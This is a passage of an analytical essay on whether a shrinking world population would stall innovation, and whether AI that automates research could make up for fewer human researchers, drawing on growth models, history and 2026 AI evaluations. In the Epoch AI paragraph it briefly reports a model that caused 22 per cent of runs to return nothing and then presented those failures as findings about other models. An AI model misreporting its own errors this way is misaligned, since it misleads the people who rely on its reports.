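The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* that rising living standards make societies more open, tolerant and democratic. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and the people around them. When most incomes are rising, most people can feel better off than they were, and they mind less if immigrants or minorities get ahead. When incomes are flat, the only way people can feel they are getting ahead is by doing better than somebody else.

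In Jones's main example, income per person would rise by about 24 per cent over the next 35 years. For someone who started work a century from now, it would rise by only about 4 per cent over the first 35 years of their career. If Friedman is right, the trouble would start well before growth reached zero, and pensions would make it worse. Raising the contribution rate from 18 to 24 per cent cuts a worker's take-home pay by about 8 per cent, twice what that later worker would gain from growth.

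Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, for example, segregation laws spread during the hard times of the late nineteenth century, and Congress passed the major civil-rights laws during the boom of the 1960s. The Great Depression is his main exception, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal. In Germany, the same depression led many people to vote for Hitler. So hard times can push politics in either direction, depending on something besides growth.

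A depression is also a poor guide to stagnation at a high level of income, because in a depression people lose jobs and homes they already had. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If wealth rather than growth protects democracy, a world where incomes stopped growing at or above the level of today's rich countries would be fairly safe. Japan supports this view, since it remained a liberal democracy through three decades of slow growth. China had some of the fastest growth in history over much of the same period and remained a one-party state.

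Lindsey has more direct evidence that decline makes politics worse. About half of American counties lost population in the 2010s, and Donald Trump won a majority in some 90 per cent of them. In the fastest-shrinking counties, 29 per cent of prime-age men were out of work, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing ones. But most of the shrinking counties lost people because the young moved away, often for lack of jobs. Those who stayed could see other places doing better, which would be less true if the whole country were shrinking.

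Eastern Europe has had both emigration and low fertility, with mixed results. Since the early 1990s, Latvia has lost nearly 30 per cent of its people and Lithuania nearly 25 per cent, yet both built democracies and grew much richer. Hungary, Lindsey's example of populists exploiting fears of national extinction, has lost a much smaller share. Depopulation may give populists an issue to campaign on, but it doesn't seem to determine whether they win.

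### Hanson's argument from competition

Hanson expects less freedom for a different reason. In *Stasis is illiberal*, he assumes that every elite would like to suppress its rivals in government, business, religion and public debate. During the past few centuries, countries whose elites suppressed rivals adopted fewer innovations and fell behind in trade and war. Elites tolerated free competition because they feared falling behind. If innovation stopped, they would lose that fear, and Hanson predicts more censorship, state religion and favouritism in the courts.

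One of Hanson's readers objected that small liberal countries such as Iceland invent far less than the Soviet Union did. This doesn't refute his mechanism, because what matters for Iceland is keeping up with inventions made anywhere. Japan isn't much of a test either, since its companies have had to compete with foreign innovators throughout its decades of slow growth. The theory is about a world in which nobody innovates, and no modern country has been in that position.

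The reader's other objection is more damaging. Liberal societies tend to innovate and to get rich, so freedom, innovation and wealth would appear together even if innovation did nothing to protect freedom. Hanson offers the general correlation and some remarks about ancient civilisations, which can't show whether innovation protects freedom. Elites would also still have reasons to fear falling behind after innovation stopped, because a country with honest courts and open markets makes better use of existing technology than a corrupt one does and would remain richer and better armed.

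*Can Liberalism Last?* describes low fertility and declining trust as crises for liberal institutions, and attributes them partly to liberalism's focus on the individual at the expense of the group. If liberal people have few children and illiberal people have many, liberal institutions could lose their supporters even while technology was still advancing.

### Stopping at a dangerous point

The philosopher William MacAskill worries more about when stagnation happens than about what it does to politics. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stops and is safe only at the top. Some technologies create dangers that later technologies remove. A civilisation stuck with 1920s technology would have kept burning fossil fuels until it used them up or wrecked the climate. One stuck at a point where a small group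 could engineer a pandemic, and nobody could reliably stop it, would face that risk every year until progress resumed.

The length of the pause matters a great deal because the risk accumulates. If the chance of a catastrophe is q each year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − q)^T

If q is one in a thousand, this is about 5 per cent over 50 years and 26 per cent over 300. If q is one in ten thousand, it is about 0.5 per cent over 50 years and 3 per cent over 300. Nobody knows the value of q. A pause as long as the one Hanson predicts would be alarming if q is one in a thousand, but tolerable if it is one in ten thousand.

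The argument also depends on progress making the world safer on balance. Lindsey uses the same image of a climber to argue that the world can't stop while it relies on fossil fuels and factory farms. That is less convincing for energy than it would have been in 1920, because people could keep replacing coal with existing solar and nuclear technology. A pause could raise or lower the risk of pandemics. If progress stopped before cheap tools for designing viruses existed, the world would be safer than if it stopped just afterwards, and perhaps safer than if progress continued. MacAskill shows that a pause could be very dangerous, but whether it would be depends on which inventions came just before it.

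### How people lose a skill

All of these arguments depend on people keeping the technology they have. Tasmania is the standard example of a place where people may have lost it. People with sophisticated tools walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, before the sea cut the island off. By the eighteenth century there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, who hunted with rocks and crude clubs, according to the science journalist Michael Balter in *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, quotes a list of things they lacked, including bone needles and stone tools with handles.

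The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled toolmaker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that somebody matches or beats the expert and becomes the next generation's model. Let a be how far the typical copy falls short and b how much copies vary. Average skill then holds steady or improves only if the number of learners, N, is at least

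N* = e^(a/b − 0.58)

Simple skills have a low value of a, so a small group can maintain them. A group needs about 1,700 people to maintain a skill with a/b equal to 8, and about 12,000 to maintain one with a/b equal to 10. A population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

Critics dispute both the facts and the explanation. Mainland Australians may have invented some of the missing tools after the sea rose, in which case Tasmanians never had them. Bone tools are stronger evidence of loss, because archaeologists find them in older Tasmanian sites but not in later ones. But people sometimes drop a tool because they no longer need it. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment and way of life than on population size, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that population size does not explain past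 changes in cultural complexity. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, however, found in 2010 that larger island populations in the Pacific had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Population probably matters somewhat, but Tasmania alone can't show how much.

Even if Henrich is right, his equation suggests, in agreement with Kremer, that such losses matter little for the world as a whole. The difficulty of the hardest skill a population can maintain rises with the logarithm of its size. If all eight billion people alive today learned from each other, a fall to one billion would lower that limit by only about 9 per cent. People can also store knowledge in books, drawings and videos, which the Tasmanians could not.

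Even in a world of eight billion people, sometimes only a few dozen practise a particular advanced skill, which weakens this reassurance. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more about ten years later, it had kept few records of the process and almost all of the experts had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that recovering the process had taken years and tens of millions of dollars. A rich country of 300 million people had lost a technology through lack of practice, and recovered it because it still had chemists and was willing to pay them.

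### Industries that need a large market

A fall in demand can cause the same kind of loss. Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008) note several well-documented cases of technological regress and build a theory in which people must keep practising a technique to pass it on. If the population falls and customers stop buying a product, its makers take up other work and their apprentices never learn the trade. Something like this happened in Britain after Roman rule ended in the fifth century. Potters who had sold to distant customers lost their markets, and pottery made on a fast wheel disappeared for nearly 300 years. Potters around the Mediterranean kept using the wheel, so the world never lost it.

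Modern industries differ greatly in how large a market they need. The average cost of a product is

F/Q + m

where F is the fixed cost of designing it and building the factory, Q is the number sold and m is the cost of making one more. Bicycles, cement and common antibiotics have low fixed costs relative to their sales, and many medium-sized countries make them. The most advanced computer chips are at the other extreme. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns. Large airliners and new medicines also have very high fixed costs.

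Suppose fixed costs make up half the price of a chip. If sales halve, the price has to rise by 50 per cent, and if sales fall to a quarter, it has to rise by 150 per cent. Many buyers would settle for an older design, which would shrink the market further. So Hanson has identified a real mechanism, and the most advanced products would probably be the first to disappear.

But sales of advanced goods depend on incomes as well as population. The rich countries have a little over a billion people today, and they buy a large share of the world's most advanced goods. A world of one billion people with similar incomes could probably support most of the same industries, with fewer competing firms and slower replacement of old models. If population fell by 1 per cent a year from nine billion, it would reach one billion after about 220 years and 100 million after about 450. The danger of widespread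 loss of technology would therefore come in the later part of Hanson's pause, if population falls that far at all.

A shrinking society could also keep older or smaller versions of industries it could no longer fully support, which would make their loss less final. If it could no longer afford to make the newest chips, it could still make those of twenty years earlier, which have a simpler supply chain. Governments could pay to keep a few factories and their engineers in practice, as they already do for some weapons. Technology would be much more likely to regress if a war or the breakdown of trade split the remaining population into small, isolated markets, because each would have to support every industry by itself.

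### Low fertility and the decline of Rome

Hanson writes in *Stasis is illiberal* that low fertility contributed to the decline of Greece and Rome, and that both became less liberal and less innovative as they declined. Lindsey believes the causation ran the other way. In his account, an empire that stops expanding loses its income from plunder and raises taxes to pay for its armies. Revolts follow, trade breaks down, and the poorer economy can no longer feed as many people.

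Hanson relies on ancient writers who complained of too few births. The Greek historian Polybius, in a passage translated in *Shortage of Population* (2019), described deserted cities and falling harvests in second-century BC Greece. He insisted that neither continual war nor disease was to blame and that people could remedy the problem themselves. About a century later, the emperor Augustus penalised unmarried and childless Romans. Hanson adds that both poor and rich families could limit their size by exposing infants, leaving them in a public place to die or be taken by strangers.

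Caldwell (2004), in *Fertility control in the classical world*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that ordinary Romans had small families. Augustus's laws were aimed at the upper classes, who had reason to want few heirs because Roman law divided an estate equally among the children. Moralists also assumed that a decadent society must be shrinking, and they had no statistics to check this. Strangers raised many abandoned infants as slaves, so abandonment reduced family size more than it reduced the population.

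The best figures on Roman birth rates come from fragments of census returns in Egypt, which cover about 1,100 people. The historians Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier used them to estimate that women had about six children each. So many children died young that this was only about enough to keep the population constant. The sample is tiny, and Egypt may not have been typical of the empire. Still, these returns are the only direct evidence of their kind, and they show a birth rate far higher than in most countries today.

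Romans had ways of limiting births, though that doesn't show how many people used them. Flemming (2020), in *Fertility control in ancient Rome*, thinks some contraceptives in medical texts probably had some effect, and that exposing infants certainly limited family size. But she reports sustained criticism of the historian John Riddle's claim that effective contraception was widespread.

Disease is a better-documented cause of population decline. Scheidel (2009), in *Roman Wellbeing and the Economic Consequences of the 'Antonine Plague'*, finds that Egyptian records from after the late second-century epidemic fit a significant fall in population, though he warns against overrating its scale. Historians can't trace the longer trend with any confidence. Scheidel (2007) explains in *Roman population size* that even the size of Italy's population under Rome is disputed. One historian thought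 Europe's population halved between the years 1 and 650, while others think it grew slowly throughout the first millennium.

The evidence can support the claims that the Roman elite had few heirs and that plague reduced the population, but not the claim that low fertility among ordinary people weakened the empire. Lindsey's account is easier to reconcile with high birth rates, but confirming it would also require better population figures than anyone has.

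The dates of political change also fit Hanson's argument badly. Athens lost its democracy to Macedonian conquerors in 322 BC, well over a century before Polybius complained that Greeks were having too few children. The Roman Republic gave way to one-man rule in the first century BC, while Rome was still conquering its neighbours and growing richer.

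## Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

Raising the share of people who do research can delay the stall in Jones's models, but that share can't rise for ever. AI is a different kind of substitute because firms can build more of it without anyone having children. To include AI in the idea production function, replace the number of people with human and AI effort added together:

Ȧ/A = α × (H + M)^λ × A^(−β)

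Here H is the number of human researchers, and M is the research that AI does, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work. If AI does a share s of all research and the number of human researchers falls at a rate η, total effort stays constant when AI effort grows at

g = η × (1 − s)/s

Suppose all research amounts to the work of 10 million people, and AI does 5 per cent of it, equivalent to 500,000 people. If the 9.5 million human researchers fall in number by 1 per cent in a year, the world loses 95,000 of them, and AI effort has to grow by 19 per cent to make up the loss. The last column of the table gives the faster growth in AI effort needed to keep productivity rising by 1 per cent a year, assuming β is 3 and λ is 1, as in Jones's main example.

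| AI's share of research | AI growth that keeps total effort constant | AI growth that keeps productivity rising 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% a year | 79% a year |
| 10% | 9% | 39% |
| 20% | 4% | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

The requirement is hardest to meet at the start. If AI effort kept growing by 19 per cent a year, AI would do half of all research after 16 years, and from then on growth of 1 per cent a year would be enough to keep total effort constant.

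Recent growth has been much faster than most of these rates. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. Most of that computing doesn't go into research, and no spending can more than double every year for long. But AI effort would need to grow quickly for only a decade or two.

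Jones's ceiling on living standards then disappears. If AI effort grows steadily by 10 per cent a year, productivity growth in this example settles at 3.3 per cent a year, however few people are left.

### When investment can produce researchers

In Jones's models, a richer world doesn't automatically have more researchers, because people don't have more children as they get richer. With AI, better technology would raise output, some of the extra output would pay for more AI, and the AI would find more ideas. Kremer described a similar loop that operated for most of history, when better technology fed more people, who then invented more.

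Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this loop makes growth accelerate. They assume that AI can do every job, so output depends only on ideas and on capital, which includes the AI workers. Let k be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if

λ/β + k > 1

They take a value of 0.32 for λ/β from Bloom and colleagues' data, close to the one third that Jones uses. Growth therefore accelerates if k is above 0.68. Suppose k is 0.8 and the economy doubles its capital. Output rises by 74 per cent directly, and doubling research eventually adds another 25 per cent through new ideas. Output therefore more than doubles, so the next doubling of capital takes less time. The condition can hold even though ideas get harder to find, and it doesn't include population.

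Output could grow very fast even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI system as productive as an average American worker cost about $15,000, and people saved at least a fifth of their income, the economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth that fast by 2100. They warn against high confidence because governments might restrict AI and nobody can quickly produce more land or energy.

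All of this assumes AI that can replace people in nearly every task. It shows that a shrinking population wouldn't stop progress once such AI existed, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it.

### When some tasks still need people

In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied a less favorable case, in which research requires many tasks and machines can do only some of them. The slowest task then limits the pace of discovery, however quickly machines finish the others.

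New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* explains the model with an example. Population grows by 0.7 per cent a year, and each year machines take over 2.3 per cent of the tasks that people still do. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so the number of people working on each grows by 3 per cent a year. Progress stays steady as machines go from doing 1 per cent of the tasks to doing 99 per cent, and it accelerates only if they take over the last task.

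With a shrinking population, the effort going into each remaining task grows at a rate of

a − η

where a is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If population falls by 1 per cent a year, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year is enough to cancel the loss. To keep productivity growing by 1 per cent a year with β at 3, machines would have to take over 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. People would then do 13 per cent of today's tasks after 50 years and about 2 per cent after a century.

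Automation might also stop before it reaches the last task. The next table shows where income would level off in Jones's main example if AI immediately took over part of research but could never do the rest. If people still do a share u of the tasks, they can put 1/u times as much effort into each, and income levels off at (1 + 3/u)^(1/3) times today's level.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Research effort compared with no AI | Ceiling on income, as a multiple of today's |
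|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.7 |

Automating nine-tenths of research would only about double the ceiling on income. But income would pass the old ceiling of 1.6 in about a decade, whereas without AI it would only approach that level over centuries.

Readers of Thomas Kwa's LessWrong post about Anthropic's researchers discussed the same limit. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

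These limits assume that researchers can't make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. Suppose AI can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If ten times as much analysis let scientists make the same discovery with a tenth of the experiments, AI would replace experimenters even though it can't run experiments. According to New Things Under the Sun, true bottlenecks probably exist for a large part of research. How far scientists can work around them probably matters as much as the share of tasks that AI can do.

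### AI research and mathematics in 2026

The most detailed evidence on AI as a researcher comes from the companies that make it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half.

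*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

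If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must have more than doubled the pace of researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve partly because companies use more computing power, which AI researchers don't supply. To double the overall pace, better methods therefore have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding methods also takes computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, speeding up discovery two to three times takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in researchers' work is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelvefold.

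A tenfold increase in research effort, if it happened in every field, would offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year for about 230 years. A doubling would offset 70 years of decline. But AI companies are an unusually favourable case, since nearly all of their research takes place on computers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose experiments, not just carry them out. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts had the same help and the same 40 hours on a single chip. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each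 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

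None of the 540 AI submissions checked for new ideas contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and none of the human experts' submissions did either. The test shows that AI can match good researchers at combining and adjusting known methods. It provides little evidence about who would come up with a new method, or about choosing which problems are worth solving.

Mathematics provides better evidence of originality, because in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in physics. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that theoretical subjects may speed up first because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so an AI system can try many ideas without waiting for a person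 or a laboratory.

### Judgment and testing

Other work remains harder for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involves judgment. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

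A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The number of tasks AI can finish without help matters most for a bottleneck, and that number was still zero. But Epoch AI had already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates making these charts.

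In most sciences, testing ideas is a larger obstacle than coming up with them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they spend most of that time on more research. But they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check what AI produces. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI is less help in the laboratory.

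The way scientists use AI fits this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Nearly all of the scientists who answered a survey still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

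A bottleneck in testing supports premise 4 only if the testing needs people. A smaller population lengthens delays caused by a shortage of technicians, but does little to lengthen those caused by a shortage of computer chips or telescope time, or by the time mice take to grow old. A richer society could also buy more equipment. The surveys show that testing is slow, but they don't separate these cases. Clinical trials need both patients and time. AI may find suitable patients faster, but researchers would still have to wait for the disease to progress.

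### Why partial automation already matters

Premise 4 is about whether anything makes up for the lost researchers, whose numbers fall slowly. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, AI can outpace the decline by taking over just over 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks each year. It has to keep doing this for as long as the population shrinks, but it doesn't have to do every job or improve itself.

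If scientists work 45 hours a week and AI already saves them seven, they can do their old work in 38 hours. If they use the saved time equally productively, they get 18 per cent more done, which would offset about 17 years of decline. The growing backlog suggests that the gain in discoveries is smaller. But this saving has come from a few years of using AI, while the number of researchers worldwide was still growing.

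Computers have been taking over research tasks for decades. Statistical software replaced calculation by hand, and search engines replaced browsing library shelves. Yet New Things Under the Sun points out that growth has been steady or slowing throughout. Jones's figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find come from a period that already had these tools. AI therefore offsets the loss of people only if it takes over tasks faster than earlier software did. METR's findings suggest that it does in AI research, but the evidence is much weaker in laboratory sciences.

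Partial automation also makes complete automation more likely. People who no longer have to write code or search the literature can work on the tasks that machines still can't do, including building better machines. In the model with bottlenecks, AI that stops at 90 per cent of tasks leaves a ceiling on income, but society gets far more research done before the population becomes small. Low fertility would lead to stagnation only if automation stopped well short of completion and stayed there for centuries.

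### Whether AI replaces customers

Even unlimited research by AI wouldn't guarantee innovation if there were too few people to buy the results. An inventor's reward depends on sales, and AI doesn't add to the demand for products such as food and medical care.

Higher incomes can make up for having fewer customers, but more so for some products than for others. Someone twice as rich doesn't need twice as many hip replacements, though she might pay more for a better one.

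In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) estimate how population affects total output, using a model of 17 world regions that includes ageing and automation. World output in 2100 is 10 per cent lower with the UN's 2024 population projections than with its 2017 projections. With the UN's low-fertility projection, output would be a third lower. Nearly all of the 10 per cent loss comes from having fewer people, since output per worker grows at almost the same rate with the 2017 and 2024 projections. The model can't be used to test whether fewer people find fewer ideas, because it takes each region's productivity growth as given, but it does show the market for new products getting smaller.

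Automation doesn't necessarily restore that market. Benzell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Benzell and Ye in which rapid automation raises American output in 2050 by 71 per cent but leaves world output almost unchanged. Investment flows to the United States, and regions with cheap labour put off automating. In their version of "transformative AI", capital's share of American income rises from about a third to 60 per cent. That is a large change, but a much smaller one than AI doing most research would be. AI in their model changes how firms produce things but doesn't speed up invention, so the model leaves out the main way AI could make everyone richer.

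AI can also make small markets worth serving. If the number of customers halves and AI halves the fixed cost of designing a product and setting up production, the average cost per customer doesn't change. In TasteVal, an AI attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. Savings of that size would matter a lot for software, and perhaps for designing drugs, but much less for chip factories, where most of the fixed cost is buildings and machines.

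Advanced chipmaking is one of the industries that a shrinking population would threaten first, and the companies that run AI are large customers of it. Their demand still depends on consumers, because they buy chips expecting people and firms to pay for what the AI does. But it could last a long time if an economy put a fifth or more of its output into building more machines and AI, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. AI therefore doesn't replace consumers, but it can raise the income of those who remain and lower the number of sales an invention needs to be profitable.

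### Whether AI will change fertility

There is little evidence yet on whether AI will raise or lower birth rates. Yango studies the question with a model in which parents choose how many children to have, and each child takes time away from paid work. In the model, better AI raises fertility modestly by raising incomes, while longer lifespans reduce it because people save more for retirement.

The effect on fertility reverses if AI can replace workers very easily. Yango considers this implausible because AI would have to substitute for labour far more readily than existing estimates suggest. But those estimates describe the effects of past technology, and AI that could replace most researchers would probably be a much closer substitute for other workers too. The model is therefore a poor guide to fertility in the case that matters most for premise 4.

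AI could affect fertility in other ways. Tutoring and household robots might reduce the time it takes to raise children, and income from AI might let parents work less. But young people who fear for their jobs might put off having children, and some might prefer an AI companion to a partner. All of this is conjecture. Births were already falling in most countries long before chatbots existed, so the continued decline since then doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers fertility overall.

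A modest rise in fertility wouldn't end population decline. If fertility rose from 1.5 to 1.6 children per woman, the population would still halve, but in 76 years instead of 62.

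## Whether transformative AI arrives before the decline matters

Premise 6 is that innovation will stop before anyone builds AI that can do most research work. Hanson has estimated how much more innovation a world with a shrinking population will produce. Whether that is enough to build such AI depends on how much more work is needed, and forecasts of that have changed a great deal since he wrote.

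### Hanson's estimate

Hanson's calculation on Overcoming Bias assumes that innovation arrives in proportion to world output, and that the economy grows exponentially until a certain date, then shrinks exponentially forever. Total output after that date is finite, so Hanson asks how long an economy that had kept growing would take to produce the same amount.

Let output be 1 a year when growth turns into decline. An economy that doubles every D years then produces, over T years, a total of

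(D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

An economy that halves every H years produces H/ln 2 over its whole future. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Since 1980 the world economy has doubled every 23.9 years on average (D). In Hanson's main case, fertility is 1.48 and the economy halves every 60 years (H) along with the population. H/D is then 2.51, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 + H/D is 1.81. Multiplying this by D gives T, which is 43 years' worth of innovation during the decline. He expects 30 more years of ordinary growth before the decline starts, for a total of 73 years' worth of innovation.

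A halving time of 30 years gives 58 years' worth and one of 120 years gives 92, so he puts the answer at roughly sixty to ninety. The 120 comes from the error in his fertility arithmetic, and the correct figure of 93 years lowers the upper end to 85. The choice of D hardly matters, since using 20 years, the economy's doubling time since 1961, lowers the main estimate only to 70.

Hanson points out that these aren't literal years. After the peak, each calendar year brings less innovation than the one before, as the table shows for his main case.

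| Calendar years from now | Years' worth of innovation by then |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 49 |
| 90 | 58 |
| 150 | 67 |
| 210 | 70 |
| No limit | 73 |

Whether AI arrives therefore depends on how much more work it needs, rather than on a fixed deadline. If it needs 40 years' worth, the decline barely delays it. If it needs 70, it arrives about two centuries from now, and if it needs 80, it never arrives.

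### How far to trust the estimate

Tying innovation to world output looks crude, but it leads to almost the same answer as Jones's model. Let r be the economy's growth rate before the peak, about 2.9 per cent a year, and η the rate at which it shrinks afterwards. Hanson's formula is then

T = ln(1 + r/η)/r

Jones's semi-endogenous model, with λ and σ equal to 1, gives the same formula with βg₀ in place of r. If β is 3 and productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, βg₀ is 3 per cent. Both r and βg₀ are the rate at which research effort has to grow to keep progress steady. Hanson's rule of thumb therefore already allows for ideas getting harder to find, at about the rate Jones uses. With productivity growing by 1 per cent a year, the 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak would raise it by about 54 per cent.

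A more doubtful assumption is that research effort can't rise relative to the economy. Hanson defended it on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. He said that places all over the world have tried for half a century to become the next Silicon Valley and most have failed, so nobody knows how to increase innovation. But a region can fail to attract innovators while the world trains more of them. Research employment in the main research countries grew by about 3 per cent a year while many of those efforts were failing. In the earlier example where the share of people doing research rises to 5 per cent, a population that starts shrinking today still gets about 139 years' worth of progress, compared with 46 if the share never rises.

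Output could also fall more slowly than population. If income per person rose by half a per cent a year during the decline, output would halve every 106 years instead of every 60, and the estimate would rise from 73 to 88. Hanson expects output to fall faster than population in the long run, because a shrinking economy loses the advantages of large-scale production.

The date of the peak matters more. A peak thirty years from now is close to the earliest forecast, which comes from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. If population instead peaks in the mid-2080s, as the UN projects, the total is about 100 years' worth. Hanson says that more careful analysis "just can't change the overall answer by that much", but a later peak or a rising research share could change it by decades, so his figure of 73 is a reasonable low estimate.

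### Why Hanson expects AI to be late

Hanson's doubts about AI matter more to premise 6 than his demography does. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. He wrote this when the language model GPT-3 was new, so 2150 was well over a century away. If AI needs more than a century of ordinary progress and the world has only 73 years' worth left, AI won't arrive before the decline matters, but if it needs ten years, it will arrive in time on any demographic forecast.

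Robin Hanson has a personal reason for caution. As a physics student in the early 1980s, he read about impressive demonstrations of AI, concluded that human-level machines must be close, and left for Silicon Valley to work on them. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* includes a related argument. Hanson thinks an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in a complicated environment, so AI researchers who think they have reproduced its core abilities may be mistaken.

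Hanson judges AI's progress by the share of world income that goes to AI rather than to human workers, not by demonstrations. That share was tiny and rising slowly when he wrote. It is a sensible measure of how much AI already matters, but it gives little warning. A share of 0.1 per cent that doubled every year would still be under 2 per cent after four years but over half after nine.

Around mid-2024 he told Manifold that AI before the pause was "unlikely". He compared recent progress to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which many people expected a wave of larger attacks that never came. He argued that one unusually high draw doesn't show that the distribution has changed. He would need to see a process that keeps producing high draws, and he saw none.

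Hanson said he had not seen better AI speed up the search for still better AI. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is a good candidate for this process. By Hanson's own test, the case for expecting faster progress is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

METR also measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they have a 50% chance of completing, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. It is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028 and a 40-year career in 2030. Even if each doubling took three years, it would reach the length of a career in about 35 years, around the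 earliest date for the population peak.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

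A more serious limitation is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests that depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore reach a time horizon of many years on software tasks and still be unable to run a research programme.

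The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is AI so good that a company would rather do without human researchers, even the best in the world, than without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

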